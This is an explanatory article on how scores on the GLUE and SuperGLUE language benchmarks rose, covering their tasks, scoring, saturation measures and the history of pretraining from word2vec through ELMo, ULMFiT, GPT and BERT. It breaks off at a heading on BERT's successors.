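# How NLP benchmark scores rose after self-supervised pretraining: GLUE, SuperGLUE and the question of a jump

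## What do language benchmarks measure, and what does it mean to saturate one?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of computer science that builds systems to classify text, translate it, answer questions about it or otherwise handle human language. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Around 2020 the most prominent were GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and SuperGLUE, two suites that each combine several language tasks into one score. A group from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind published GLUE in 2018, and largely the same group published the harder SuperGLUE in 2019.

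Both suites appeared just as the field was adopting self-supervised pretraining, in which a developer trains a model to predict parts of a large body of unlabelled text before adapting it to a particular task. Scores rose quickly. The best systems passed GLUE's human baseline, the score of human annotators on the same tests, about a year after the suite's release, and had passed SuperGLUE's by May 2021. It is less clear whether this rise departed from the earlier pace of progress or continued it, and the answer depends a good deal on what one measures.

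### Labels, test data and leaderboards

A benchmark task consists of examples and labels. In SST-2, one of the GLUE tasks, each example is a sentence from a film review that human annotators have labelled "positive" or "negative". A system learns from about 67,000 training sentences, and researchers score it on about 1,800 separate test sentences. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes this split as the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. A system that had only memorised its training sentences would do badly on new ones.

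A benchmark works only while its test answers stay hidden. For four of GLUE's nine tasks, the test labels had never been published. A researcher who wants a GLUE score downloads the test sentences without labels, runs a system on them and uploads the predictions to a website, which scores them against the labels and ranks the system on a public leaderboard. Each score reveals a little about the hidden labels, so a team with unlimited attempts could tune its system to them. The organisers therefore allow only two submissions a day and, on SuperGLUE, no more than six a month.

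### The tasks

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) built its nine main tasks from existing English datasets that the field already regarded as hard and interesting. The table lists these datasets with the results that *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported for BERT, a pretrained model that Google researchers released in 2018. Where a task has two results, the last column shows their average.

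| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | BERT's results | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is acceptable English | 8,500 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | whether a film-review sentence is positive | 67,000 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 85.4 / 89.3 | 87.35 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | 87.6 / 86.5 | 87.05 |
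| QQP | whether two Quora questions ask the same thing | 364,000 | 89.3 / 72.1 | 80.7 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open another | 393,000 | 86.7 / 85.9 | 86.3 |
| QNLI | whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question | 108,000 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| RTE | whether one text entails another | 2,500 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| WNLI | whether a sentence still follows once a noun replaces its pronoun | 634 | 65.1 | 65.1 |

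Four of these tasks test entailment or something close to it. One text entails another if a reader of the first could conclude that the second is true. In one RTE example, the first text is a report that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44, and the system must decide whether it follows that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did, but the text doesn't imply it, so the right label is "not entailment".

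The Quora paraphrase data treat "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" as the same question, but questions about the best resources for learning Ukrainian and for learning Turkish as different. Some labels are less obvious, such as the one that makes "How do you know if you're in love?" a paraphrase of a question that adds "or just attracted to someone". Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that would reproduce such labels.

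WNLI tests pronoun resolution. In one example, Mark tells Pete many lies about himself, which Pete includes in his book, followed by "He should have been more truthful." A person sees at once that "he" is Mark, though the grammar allows either man. The original problems were written so that simple word statistics would not help.

GLUE allowed only single sentences and pairs of sentences as input. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, RTE and the pronoun problems, and added six others, several of them with longer texts. Three of the six are reading comprehension tasks. In BoolQ the system uses a Wikipedia passage to answer a yes/no question that somebody typed into Google. One question is whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product, and the answer is no, because the passage states that the Barq family owns the drink and Coca-Cola bottles it.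 MultiRC has questions whose answers draw on several sentences of a paragraph, and ReCoRD has news stories with a name to fill in. The other three are COPA, where the system picks the likelier cause or effect of an event; WiC, where it decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences; and CommitmentBank, an entailment task about how far a speaker is committed to the truth of a clause. CommitmentBank has only 250 training examples, and seven of the eight tasks have fewer than 10,000.

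The SuperGLUE team chose these eight tasks partly because people did them well and the pretrained models of early 2019 did them badly. It received about 30 proposals, ran both BERT and human annotators on the candidates that met its other criteria, and dropped any task on which the annotators did poorly or BERT came too close to them. It rejected a paraphrase task called PAWS, for instance, because BERT got 91.9% right and the annotators 84%. SuperGLUE is therefore not a cross-section of language ability, and the wide gap between people and machines at its launch was a result of how the tasks were chosen.

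### How one score comes out of many

The tasks are scored on different scales. Most use accuracy, the percentage of right answers, which can be high even for a system that gives the same answer every time. About 63% of the Quora pairs are not paraphrases, so a system that always answered "no" would be about 63% accurate. GLUE therefore also reports F1 for this task, which combines the share of true paraphrases a system finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. A system that always answered "no" would get an F1 of zero. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and gives 0 to uninformed guessing; the table multiplies it by 100. A score of 60.5 on CoLA is therefore much better than 65.1 on WNLI, which is what a system gets by always giving the more common answer.

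The overall score ignores these differences. The organisers first average the metrics within each task, then average the tasks with equal weight. For BERT on the Quora pairs, (89.3 + 72.1) / 2 = 80.7. The nine task scores in the last column add up to 724.7, and

724.7 / 9 = 80.5,

which is BERT's GLUE score.

WNLI, with 634 training examples, counts as much in this sum as MNLI, with 393,000. WNLI has 146 test examples and MNLI about 20,000, so one right answer on WNLI moves the GLUE score about 137 times as far as one on MNLI. This weighting has a large effect on comparisons with people. Nangia and Bowman's annotators scored 87.1 overall, 6.6 points above BERT. They led by 30.8 points on WNLI and 23.5 on RTE, and those two leads, averaged over the nine tasks, account for about six of the 6.6 points. On the other seven tasks, BERT and the annotators were almost level on average, because BERT's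 wins on the paraphrase tasks made up for its losses elsewhere. A system with quite different scores on the individual tasks could also have a GLUE score of 80.5.

SuperGLUE's designers weighted its tasks equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for any other weighting. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) replaced the ordinary average with geometric and harmonic means, which a single very low score lowers more. On SuperGLUE, this moved the human annotators from third place back to first, ahead of DeBERTa, then the top model. The result is weaker than it looks because the calculation includes two diagnostic sets that the official score leaves out, and people do especially well on those. On the eight official tasks alone, DeBERTa leads in their data on both the geometric mean (89.9 to 89.1) and the harmonic mean (89.5 to 88.3).

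The choice of tasks seems to matter more than the kind of average. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) ranked 55 models on each SuperGLUE task and found an average rank correlation of 0.648 with the overall ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. Different subsets of the eight tasks also produced very different top fives, although models that were poor at everything rarely reached them. An overall score can therefore separate a strong generation of systems from a weak one fairly well, but the order among the leaders depends partly on which tasks the designers picked.

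### Launch gap and share of the gap closed

Raw points are hard to compare across benchmarks because the score a trivial program can get differs from one to the next. On SuperGLUE, a program that always gives the most frequent answer scores 47.1. A more useful starting point is the launch gap, which is the human baseline minus the best system's score when the benchmark was published. The best system in the original GLUE paper scored 70.0, so GLUE's launch gap was 87.1 − 70.0 = 17.1 points. SuperGLUE's was 89.8 − 71.5 = 18.3.

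The share of the gap closed is the points gained since launch divided by the launch gap. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a gain of 10.5 points, which closed 61% of the 17.1-point gap. A system that matches the human baseline has closed 100% of the gap, and one that beats it has closed more than 100%.

Both numbers can be skewed by a weak human baseline or weak first systems. GLUE launched without human scores on its nine main tasks, so its gap was unknown until Nangia and Bowman published a baseline in 2019. Their estimate was deliberately conservative, based on crowdworkers who had 20 practice examples per task. The gap also depends on how much effort the benchmark's creators put into their first systems, because weak ones make the gap wider and early progress look faster.

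### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are at or near its ceiling, so that it no longer distinguishes between systems. The ceiling is usually below 100, since test sets contain wrong and debatable labels that no good system would reproduce.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) argues that reaching human level is different from saturation, because systems can still differ measurably after they pass the human score. For example, the best system on GLUE had scored 88.4 by early July 2019, above the human score of 87.1, but the top score rose to 90.8 by May 2021. By then, the first and sixth entries on the leaderboard were half a point apart, a gap that seven more correct answers on WNLI would close.

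Akhtar and colleagues set two conditions for saturation: the top systems must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be near the highest observed. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which a better method may end. They measure the first condition with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the expected statistical error in that gap. The index runs from 0 to 1, and values near 1 mean that the top scores differ by no more than noise. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher.

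That count should be read with some caution. When the researchers estimate the error, they replace the size of the test set with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. Suppose the best system scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 1,000 questions. With the square root, the index is 0.94, which they class as "very high" saturation. With the full 1,000, it is 0.13, which is "low". When they checked this choice, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, but the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed, so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

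### Two readings of the rise

The rise in GLUE and SuperGLUE scores has two possible explanations. Pretraining may have caused a jump, meaning progress well above what the earlier trend predicted. The size of such a jump can be measured as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. Alternatively, the earlier trend may have continued, and scores passed the human baselines so soon because the baselines were already close.

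Both patterns occur across benchmarks more widely. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 curves of best results over time, from language and computer vision, by their shape. The largest group, 460 curves, most resembled steady growth, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed nearly flat before a late burst. In language tasks they saw modest gains until 2018 and then "a slight clustering" of large ones in 2018–2019, possibly because systems improved sharply while scores still had room to rise. But they measured each gain as a fraction of all the progress recorded on that benchmark, which makes individual gains look large on benchmarks with a short history, and many language benchmarks began in those years.

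GLUE can hardly show whether scores jumped, because it has no scores from before 2018. Researchers did later test some older methods on it, and Skip-Thought, a sentence encoder from 2015, scored 61.3, against 66.2 for GenSen, from 2018. But they trained only a small classifier on top of each encoder, so the scores understate what the older methods could do with tuning for each task. Evidence of an earlier trend has to come from benchmarks that researchers were already using before BERT.

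## How did pretraining move from word vectors to contextual embeddings?

Researchers were pretraining parts of language systems on unlabelled text ten years before GLUE. They used the pretrained part in a task model, the network that learns from a benchmark's labelled examples. Between 2013 and 2018 the pretrained part grew, though not steadily, from a table of word vectors to almost the whole network.

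### One vector per word

A neural network calculates with numbers, so the first layer of a language system turns each word into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. If these vectors start out random, the task model has to learn from its labelled examples alone that "dreadful" and "awful" mean much the same, and most benchmarks have too few examples for that.

Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, trained one network on several tasks at once. For most tasks, such as marking parts of speech or finding names, it learned from labelled sentences. For one, it learned from raw text, without labels, to estimate whether a sentence made sense. The tasks shared some of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the labelled tasks also benefited from the raw text. A follow-up, *Natural Language Processing (almost) from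 Scratch* (2011), used about 852 million words of raw text. When the 2008 paper won a "Test of Time" award ten years later, Facebook, which by then employed both researchers, wrote that the paper's ideas had taken several years to become mainstream.

Word2vec made word vectors quick to pretrain. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google (2013) learned good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Word2vec has two variants. CBOW predicts a word from the words around it, and skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle.

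Skip-gram goes through the training text one word at a time. For a text of T words, it looks for the vectors that make this average as large as possible:

(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ)

Here wₜ is the word at position t, and j covers the positions up to c words to the left and right. With c = 2, the word "sat" in "the cat sat on the mat" yields four predictions: "the", "cat", "on" and "the". Each word x has two vectors, v(x) for when it is the middle word and u(x) for when it is a neighbour. The probability of finding b near a is

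p(b | a) = exp(u(b) · v(a)) / Σₓ exp(u(x) · v(a)),

where the dot product u(b) · v(a) is large if the two vectors point the same way, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Since "dreadful" and "awful" occur near similar words, they have to make similar predictions, and training gives them similar vectors.

The sum takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) used a vocabulary of 692,000 words, drawn from a billion words of news. One of their shortcuts was to train the vectors to distinguish a true neighbour from a few words drawn at random. The resulting vectors encode some relations between words as directions. For example, subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector whose nearest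 word is "Paris".

GloVe, from 2014, instead counts how often words occur near each other across the whole text, then finds vectors that approximately reproduce those counts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Word Representation Models* (2020) classes this method as matrix factorisation. A widely used version was trained on 840 billion words and symbols of web text. With either method, the result is a table with one vector per word, which fills the first layer of the task model.

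*Learned in Translation* (McCann, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017) compared the same task models with random vectors and with GloVe vectors. GloVe raised the validation scores on seven tasks by 2.7 to 10.6 points. But all the layers above the word-vector table, including those that combine words into sentences, still started from random weights.

A table also holds only one vector for each word, whatever the sentence. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters et al., 2018) illustrates the problem with "play". Its nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors include "game", "players", "football" and "multiplayer", so the vector mostly reflects sport and games. A sentence about a Broadway play gets the same vector, and the task model must learn the difference from its own labelled examples.

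### Pretraining the layers that combine words

In the mid-2010s, researchers commonly combined word vectors with a recurrent neural network. It processes a text one word at a time and after each word updates a vector, the hidden state, that represents the text so far. The usual version was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which is better than a basic recurrent network at carrying information over long stretches of text.

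*Skip-Thought Vectors* (Kiros, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) applied the skip-gram idea to sentences. One recurrent network, the encoder, turns a sentence into a single vector, and two others are trained to generate the sentences before and after it from that vector. Given "I could see the cat on the steps", for example, they should produce "I got back home" and "This was strange". The training text was 11,038 books with 74 million sentences. The researchers then froze the encoder's weights and trained only a linear classifier on the sentence vectors for each task, an approach known as feature extraction. On MRPC, the news paraphrase task that later became part of GLUE, this reached 73.0% accuracy, or 75.8% with some hand-designed features added, against 77.4% for the best published system.

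A few months later, Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, pretrained an LSTM either as a language model, which predicts the next word, or as an autoencoder, which compresses a whole document into the hidden state and then tries to reproduce it. They started the task model from all the pretrained weights, in both the word vectors and the LSTM, and fine-tuned it by continuing to adjust those weights on the labelled examples.

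The main test was IMDb, a set of film reviews with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled training examples. An LSTM without pretraining got 13.5% of the test reviews wrong, and one that started from word2vec vectors got 10.0% wrong. Pretraining the whole LSTM as an autoencoder lowered the error to 7.24%, slightly better than the previous best of 7.42%. Pretraining it as a language model lowered the error to 7.64%, though the paper's text gives 8.98%.

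Another of their experiments compares pretraining only the word vectors with pretraining the whole network on the same unlabelled text, 7.9 million Amazon film reviews. On short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, pretraining only the word vectors gave an error of 23.3%, and pretraining the whole LSTM gave 16.7%. This gap probably overstates the difference between the two methods, because an LSTM with no pretraining got 20.3%, which suggests that the run with word vectors was weak. The autoencoder also got 20.3% when it was pretrained only on the small Rotten Tomatoes dataset, so the benefit here came from the outside text.

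*Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) extended the idea to tasks that produce text. It used the weights of one language model to initialise the network that processes the input, and those of a second to initialise the network that generates the output. However, fine-tuning did not catch on. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, note that Dai and Le's method overfitted with 10,000 labelled examples, learning them without generalising, and needed millions of documents of the same kind as those in the task to do well.

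### Encoders trained on labelled data

The next two methods kept the pretrained network frozen. They also followed computer vision, where researchers routinely pretrained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both learned from human-made target outputs during pretraining, so neither was self-supervised.

In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) trained a sentence encoder, InferSent, on the 570,000 sentence pairs of SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), which people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and a classifier predicts the label from the two vectors, their product and their difference. Training took less than a day, compared with a month for the best version of Skip-Thought, and InferSent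 did better than Skip-Thought on most tasks.

Neither encoder added much to word vectors on a set of film reviews. A plain average of GloVe vectors gave 78.7% accuracy, the best Skip-Thought version 79.4% and InferSent 79.9%, while a network trained directly on the task reached 83.1%. InferSent had a larger lead on SICK, a small entailment dataset, with 86.3% against 78.6% for the GloVe average. But an LSTM with random weights on top of the GloVe vectors got 83.4%, so more than half of that lead came from adding an LSTM, even without training it.

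McCann and colleagues pretrained an encoder on English-to-German translation. The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence once from left to right and once from right to left. For each word it produces a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. They called these vectors CoVe, for context vectors, and such vectors are now generally known as contextual embeddings. The task model receives each word's GloVe and CoVe vectors side by side, and the encoder stays frozen.

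GloVe had added between 2.7 and 10.6 points on the seven tasks, and CoVe added a further 0.2 to 3.5. The gain depended on the amount of translation data. CoVe helped most when its encoder had trained on about 7 million sentence pairs, while an encoder trained on only 30,000 image captions did worse than GloVe alone on three of the seven tasks. This was a practical limit because translated text is much scarcer than text in one language.

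### ELMo

ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) used the same general design as CoVe but was trained to predict words instead of translate, so it could learn from any text. Context2vec had already used unlabelled text to produce contextual embeddings in 2016, and Peters and some of his colleagues had tried a similar approach in 2017.

ELMo's pretrained network consists of two language models. The forward model predicts each word from the words before it, and the backward model predicts it from the words after it:

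p(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁) and p(wₖ | wₖ₊₁, …, w_N)

Each model has two LSTM layers, and both learn from the same 30 million or so sentences. For the word at position k, they provide three vectors. The first, h₀(k), comes from the input layer and doesn't depend on context. The other two, h₁(k) and h₂(k), come from the LSTM layers, and each joins a forward and a backward state. CoVe and the 2017 method passed on only the top layer. ELMo passes on a weighted sum of all three:

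ELMo(k) = γ · [s₀h₀(k) + s₁h₁(k) + s₂h₂(k)]

The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the result. The task model learns these four numbers from its labelled examples, so each task can have its own mixture.

The mixture is useful because the layers hold somewhat different information. When Peters and colleagues tested the layers separately, the first LSTM layer was better at marking parts of speech (97.3% against 96.8%), and the second was better at choosing the right dictionary sense of a word (69.0 against 67.4). Always picking the first sense scores 65.9. For "play" in a sentence about baseball, the closest match was in a sentence about a player's fielding and hitting. For "play" in a sentence about Broadway, it was in a sentence about actors in a successful play.

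Peters and colleagues tested ELMo on six tasks. For each, they trained a strong existing type of model with and without ELMo vectors. The models without ELMo already had pretrained word vectors, so the comparison measures what context adds to them. Scores are accuracy for SNLI and SST-5 and F1 for the rest.

| Task | What the system does | Previous best single model | Without ELMo | With ELMo | Error reduction |
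|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 24.9% |
| SNLI | decides whether one sentence entails another | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 5.8% |
| Semantic role labelling | works out who did what to whom | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 17.2% |
| Coreference | groups the words that refer to the same thing | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 9.8% |
| Named entities | finds names of people, places and organisations | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 | 21% |
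| SST-5 | rates a film-review sentence on a five-step scale | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 6.8% |

The last column shows the share of the remaining error that ELMo removed. On SQuAD, the model without ELMo was 18.9 points short of 100, and ELMo recovered 4.7 of those points, or 24.9%. The paper's summary gives the range as 6–20%, which is narrower than the range in its results.

ELMo improved every model, but it beat the previous best systems by less, between 0.1 and 3.2 points. The 0.1-point lead, on SNLI, was smaller than the variation between training runs. The previous best systems for named entities and SST-5 already used contextual vectors, from the 2017 language model and CoVe respectively, so ELMo's lead on those tasks measures only the latest step in the move from fixed to contextual vectors. The larger figures in the last column measure the whole move.

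Most of that benefit came from context and little from mixing the layers. On SQuAD's development set (held-out examples for checking a model before the final test), the model scored 80.8 without ELMo, 84.7 with only ELMo's top layer and 85.2 with the learned mixture. The benefit also didn't depend much on the LSTM. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) reports a controlled comparison of GloVe vectors with contextual vectors from several kinds of language model on four tasks. LSTMs did best, but every kind beat GloVe, with relative improvements of 13–25% in most cases and 6–13% on MultiNLI, the source of GLUE's MNLI task.

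ELMo also reduced the need for labelled data. In semantic role labelling, the model with ELMo did about as well with 1% of the training examples as the model without it did with 10%. But everything above the vectors was still designed separately for each task and trained from scratch. Peters and colleagues usually trained the language models for one more pass on the task's sentences, ignoring the labels, and then froze them. This raised development accuracy on SNLI from 88.9% to 89.5% but made almost no difference for sentiment.

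### ULMFiT

ULMFiT (Universal Language Model Fine-tuning), which Howard and Ruder published within weeks of the ELMo paper, returned to Dai and Le's approach and dealt with its need for data. Its network is an ordinary three-layer LSTM language model, and training has three stages:

1. The language model learns to predict the next word on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words.
2. It continues to predict the next word, now on text from the target task, such as film reviews. This stage needs no labels.
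3. Two small new layers on top turn the language model into a classifier, which learns from the labelled examples.

ULMFiT is a fine-tuning method because its third stage uses the labelled examples to update the pretrained layers as well as the two new layers, which start from scratch. CoVe and ELMo keep the pretrained network fixed while training on the labelled examples and feed its output to another model.

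Howard and Ruder tested the difference on held-out validation data. Updating only the last layer, which is close to feature extraction, gave an error of 6.49% on IMDb and 16.09% on TREC-6, a set of 5,500 questions to sort by type. Full ULMFiT got 5.00% and 5.69%. Updating every layer at once was no better than updating only the last on IMDb, at 6.87%, because large updates can erase what the network learned in pretraining. To guard against this, ULMFiT uses gradual unfreezing, which starts with the last layer and adds one more after each pass through the data. It also divides the step size by 2.6 for each layer down, so that lower layers change less, and raises the step size briefly before lowering it over the rest of training.

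The stage that contributed most depended on the dataset. On IMDb, the error rose from 5.00% to 5.63% without the Wikipedia stage and to 6.99% without the second stage. On the much smaller TREC-6, removing the Wikipedia stage did more harm, giving an error of 10.67%, compared with 6.38% without the second stage. General text therefore helped most when the task had little text of its own, which is where Dai and Le's method struggled.

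On the IMDb test set, ULMFiT's error was 4.6%, against 5.9% for the best earlier system and 8.2% for CoVe. The 4.6% came from averaging the predictions of two classifiers, one built on a forward and one on a backward language model. A single classifier got 5.3%. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reports an independent rerun of the published code, with somewhat worse results. Howard and Ruder claim error reductions of 18–24% over the state of the art on most of their six datasets, but their results show reductions that large on only three, and reductions of 2–8% on the others.

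All six datasets were for text classification. Howard and Ruder thought that tasks with more complex interactions, such as entailment and question answering, might need new ways to pretrain and fine-tune. Later in 2018, GPT and BERT used fine-tuning for both tasks, with a different type of network.

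## What did GPT and BERT change?

GPT and BERT kept ULMFiT's approach of pretraining a whole network and then fine-tuning it. They replaced the LSTM with a transformer and extended fine-tuning from text classification to entailment, paraphrase and question answering. Each used one pretrained network with a small output layer instead of the separate models that researchers had been designing for each task. They differ mainly in pretraining, where GPT predicts each word from the words before it and BERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides.

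### The transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed the transformer for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In an LSTM, information from the first word of a text must last through nineteen updates to reach the twentieth. A transformer connects any two positions directly, through a calculation called attention. It can also process all the positions of a training text at once, which makes training on parallel hardware much faster.

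In each layer, the network computes three vectors for every position: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at each position j and turns the results into weights:

a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by √d keeps the dot products from growing too large. The new vector for position i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For example, if the scaled dot products in a three-word text are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first word contributes most. Each layer does several of these calculations in parallel, called attention heads, and then passes each position's vector through a small feed-forward network. Attention alone does not depend on word order, so the model adds a position vector to each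 input vector.

The translation system has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the source sentence, and each position can use every other position. The decoder generates the translation word by word, so it sets the weights of all later positions to zero. GPT uses only a decoder, and BERT uses only an encoder.

### GPT

OpenAI released GPT in June 2018. It is a language model with an ordinary left-to-right objective, and pretraining makes this sum as large as possible:

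Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

Here uᵢ is the token (a word or piece of a word) at position i, and k is the number of earlier tokens the network can use. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues gave the network 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. They trained it on sequences of 512 tokens from BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them fantasy, romance and adventure. They wanted long continuous passages. ELMo's training text was about the same size, but its sentences were shuffled.

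The first GPT paper doesn't state the model's number of weights, but a later overview of the GPT series puts it at 117 million. OpenAI said training took one month on eight GPUs (graphics processors) and used about 5GB of text.

For each benchmark task, Radford and colleagues added one output layer, which turns the final vector of the last token into a probability for each label. For tasks with several texts, they kept the same network and rearranged the input. For entailment, they joined the two texts with a delimiter between them. Two sentences being compared as paraphrases have no natural order, so the network processes them in both orders and adds the resulting vectors. For multiple-choice questions, it processes the passage and question once with each possible answer and compares the scores. The only new weights are in the output layer and the delimiter vectors.

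For most tasks, fine-tuning GPT took three passes through the labelled examples, in batches of 32, with a learning rate (the step size) of 6.25 × 10⁻⁵. The network also continued to predict the next word during fine-tuning, and this objective had half the weight of the task objective. GPT did not use ULMFiT's gradual unfreezing.

GPT's left-to-right rule still applies during fine-tuning. In an entailment input, the vectors for the first text can't depend on the second text, so only the positions after the delimiter can combine information from both.

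### BERT's pretraining

Google published BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) in October 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) wanted every layer to use the context on both sides of each word. ELMo had used both sides only by joining the outputs of two one-directional models.

Next-word prediction doesn't work in a network that uses both sides, because the answer is already in the input. It isn't enough to stop a position from attending to itself. In one layer the neighbouring vectors would absorb the word, and in the next layer the word's own position could recover it from them. BERT therefore hides some of the words and predicts only those, which is masked language modelling. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random and treats them as follows:

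- 80% of the time, it replaces the token with a special mask symbol, so "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is" and a mask.
- 10% of the time, it substitutes a random token, which might give "my dog is apple".
- 10% of the time, it leaves the token unchanged.

In a sequence of 512 tokens, BERT has to predict about 77, of which about 61 are masked, 8 are replaced with random tokens and 8 are left unchanged. Pretraining uses this mixture because the mask symbol never occurs in the benchmark tasks. Since a visible word may be a substitute, the network can't ignore the positions that have no mask. The exact proportions mattered little after fine-tuning, as accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.4% for all six mixtures that Devlin and colleagues tried.

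BERT's other pretraining task is next-sentence prediction. The model receives two passages and predicts whether the second one follows the first in the corpus or was chosen at random. Each case occurs half the time. For example, "The man went to the store" might be paired with a sentence about buying a gallon of milk or with one about penguins. Devlin and colleagues included this task because entailment and question answering depend on the relation between two texts. The task was easy for the finished model, which got 97–98% of cases right.

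BERT came in two sizes. BERT Base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million weights, about as many as GPT. BERT Large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million weights. Both were pretrained on BooksCorpus (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million). Pretraining took four days, on 16 of Google's TPU chips for Base and on 64 for Large. To save time, the team used sequences of only 128 tokens for the first 90% of the training steps, because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length.

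Devlin and colleagues kept BERT's design close to GPT's so that they could compare the two methods. But BERT was trained on about four times as much text, in batches four times as large, so the difference between the two models' published scores doesn't measure only the effect of using context from both directions.

### One entailment example, step by step

OpenAI's announcement of GPT quotes a pair of sentences from SNLI, which people had labelled as a contradiction. The first is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people." The second is "A man is driving down a lonely road." A version of BERT Large fine-tuned for three-way entailment processes the pair like this:

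1. It splits the sentences into tokens, 14 for the first and 9 for the second, counting the full stops. It puts a classification marker at the start and a separator after each sentence, which makes 26 tokens.
2. It turns each token into a vector of 1,024 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors. One stands for the token, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to.
3. The vectors pass through 24 transformer layers. Every token can attend to every other, so the vector for "lonely" can draw on "crowd" and the vector for "crowd" on "lonely".
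4. The output layer uses only the final vector of the classification marker, C. It multiplies C by a matrix W that has one row for each label, and this gives three scores.
5. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For label y with score z(y), the probability is exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z), where the sum runs over all three labels.

If the scores are 3.0 for contradiction, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for entailment, their exponentials are 20.09, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 22.10. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 91%, 7% and 2%, so BERT predicts contradiction.

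During fine-tuning, the training loss for this example is −log 0.91, or about 0.1. If the annotators had chosen neutral, the loss would be about 2.6, and the weights would change much more. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, but only the matrix W, with 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 weights, starts from random values.

Other tasks also need few new parameters. To answer a SQuAD question from a Wikipedia passage, BERT learns one new vector for the start of the answer and another for its end. It takes the dot product of each with the final vector of every token, then chooses the span with the highest combined score.

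### The fine-tuning recipe

Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each GLUE task with three passes through the training examples, in batches of 32. This comes to about 37,000 updates on MNLI, GLUE's largest task, and fewer than 240 on RTE, one of the smallest. They tried learning rates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 × 10⁻⁵ and chose the best for each task on its development set.

BERT Large sometimes gave unstable results on the small datasets, so the team fine-tuned it several times, each time with a new random output layer and a new order of examples, and kept the version that did best on the development set. Each of the paper's results takes at most an hour to reproduce on a single Cloud TPU, starting from the pretrained weights. Google released those weights, so a small research group could get close to the published scores without paying for the pretraining, and much later work started from them.

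Some tasks did not require updating the whole network. Devlin and colleagues also used BERT as Peters and colleagues had used ELMo, by freezing it and training a two-layer LSTM on its vectors. For finding names of people, places and organisations, the best frozen version scored 96.1 on the development set, against 96.4 for fine-tuned BERT Base. The bigger practical advantage of fine-tuning was that it didn't need the extra LSTM.

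### What the successors altered

The models that followed BERT mostly kept the sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning and altered one or two parts of it.

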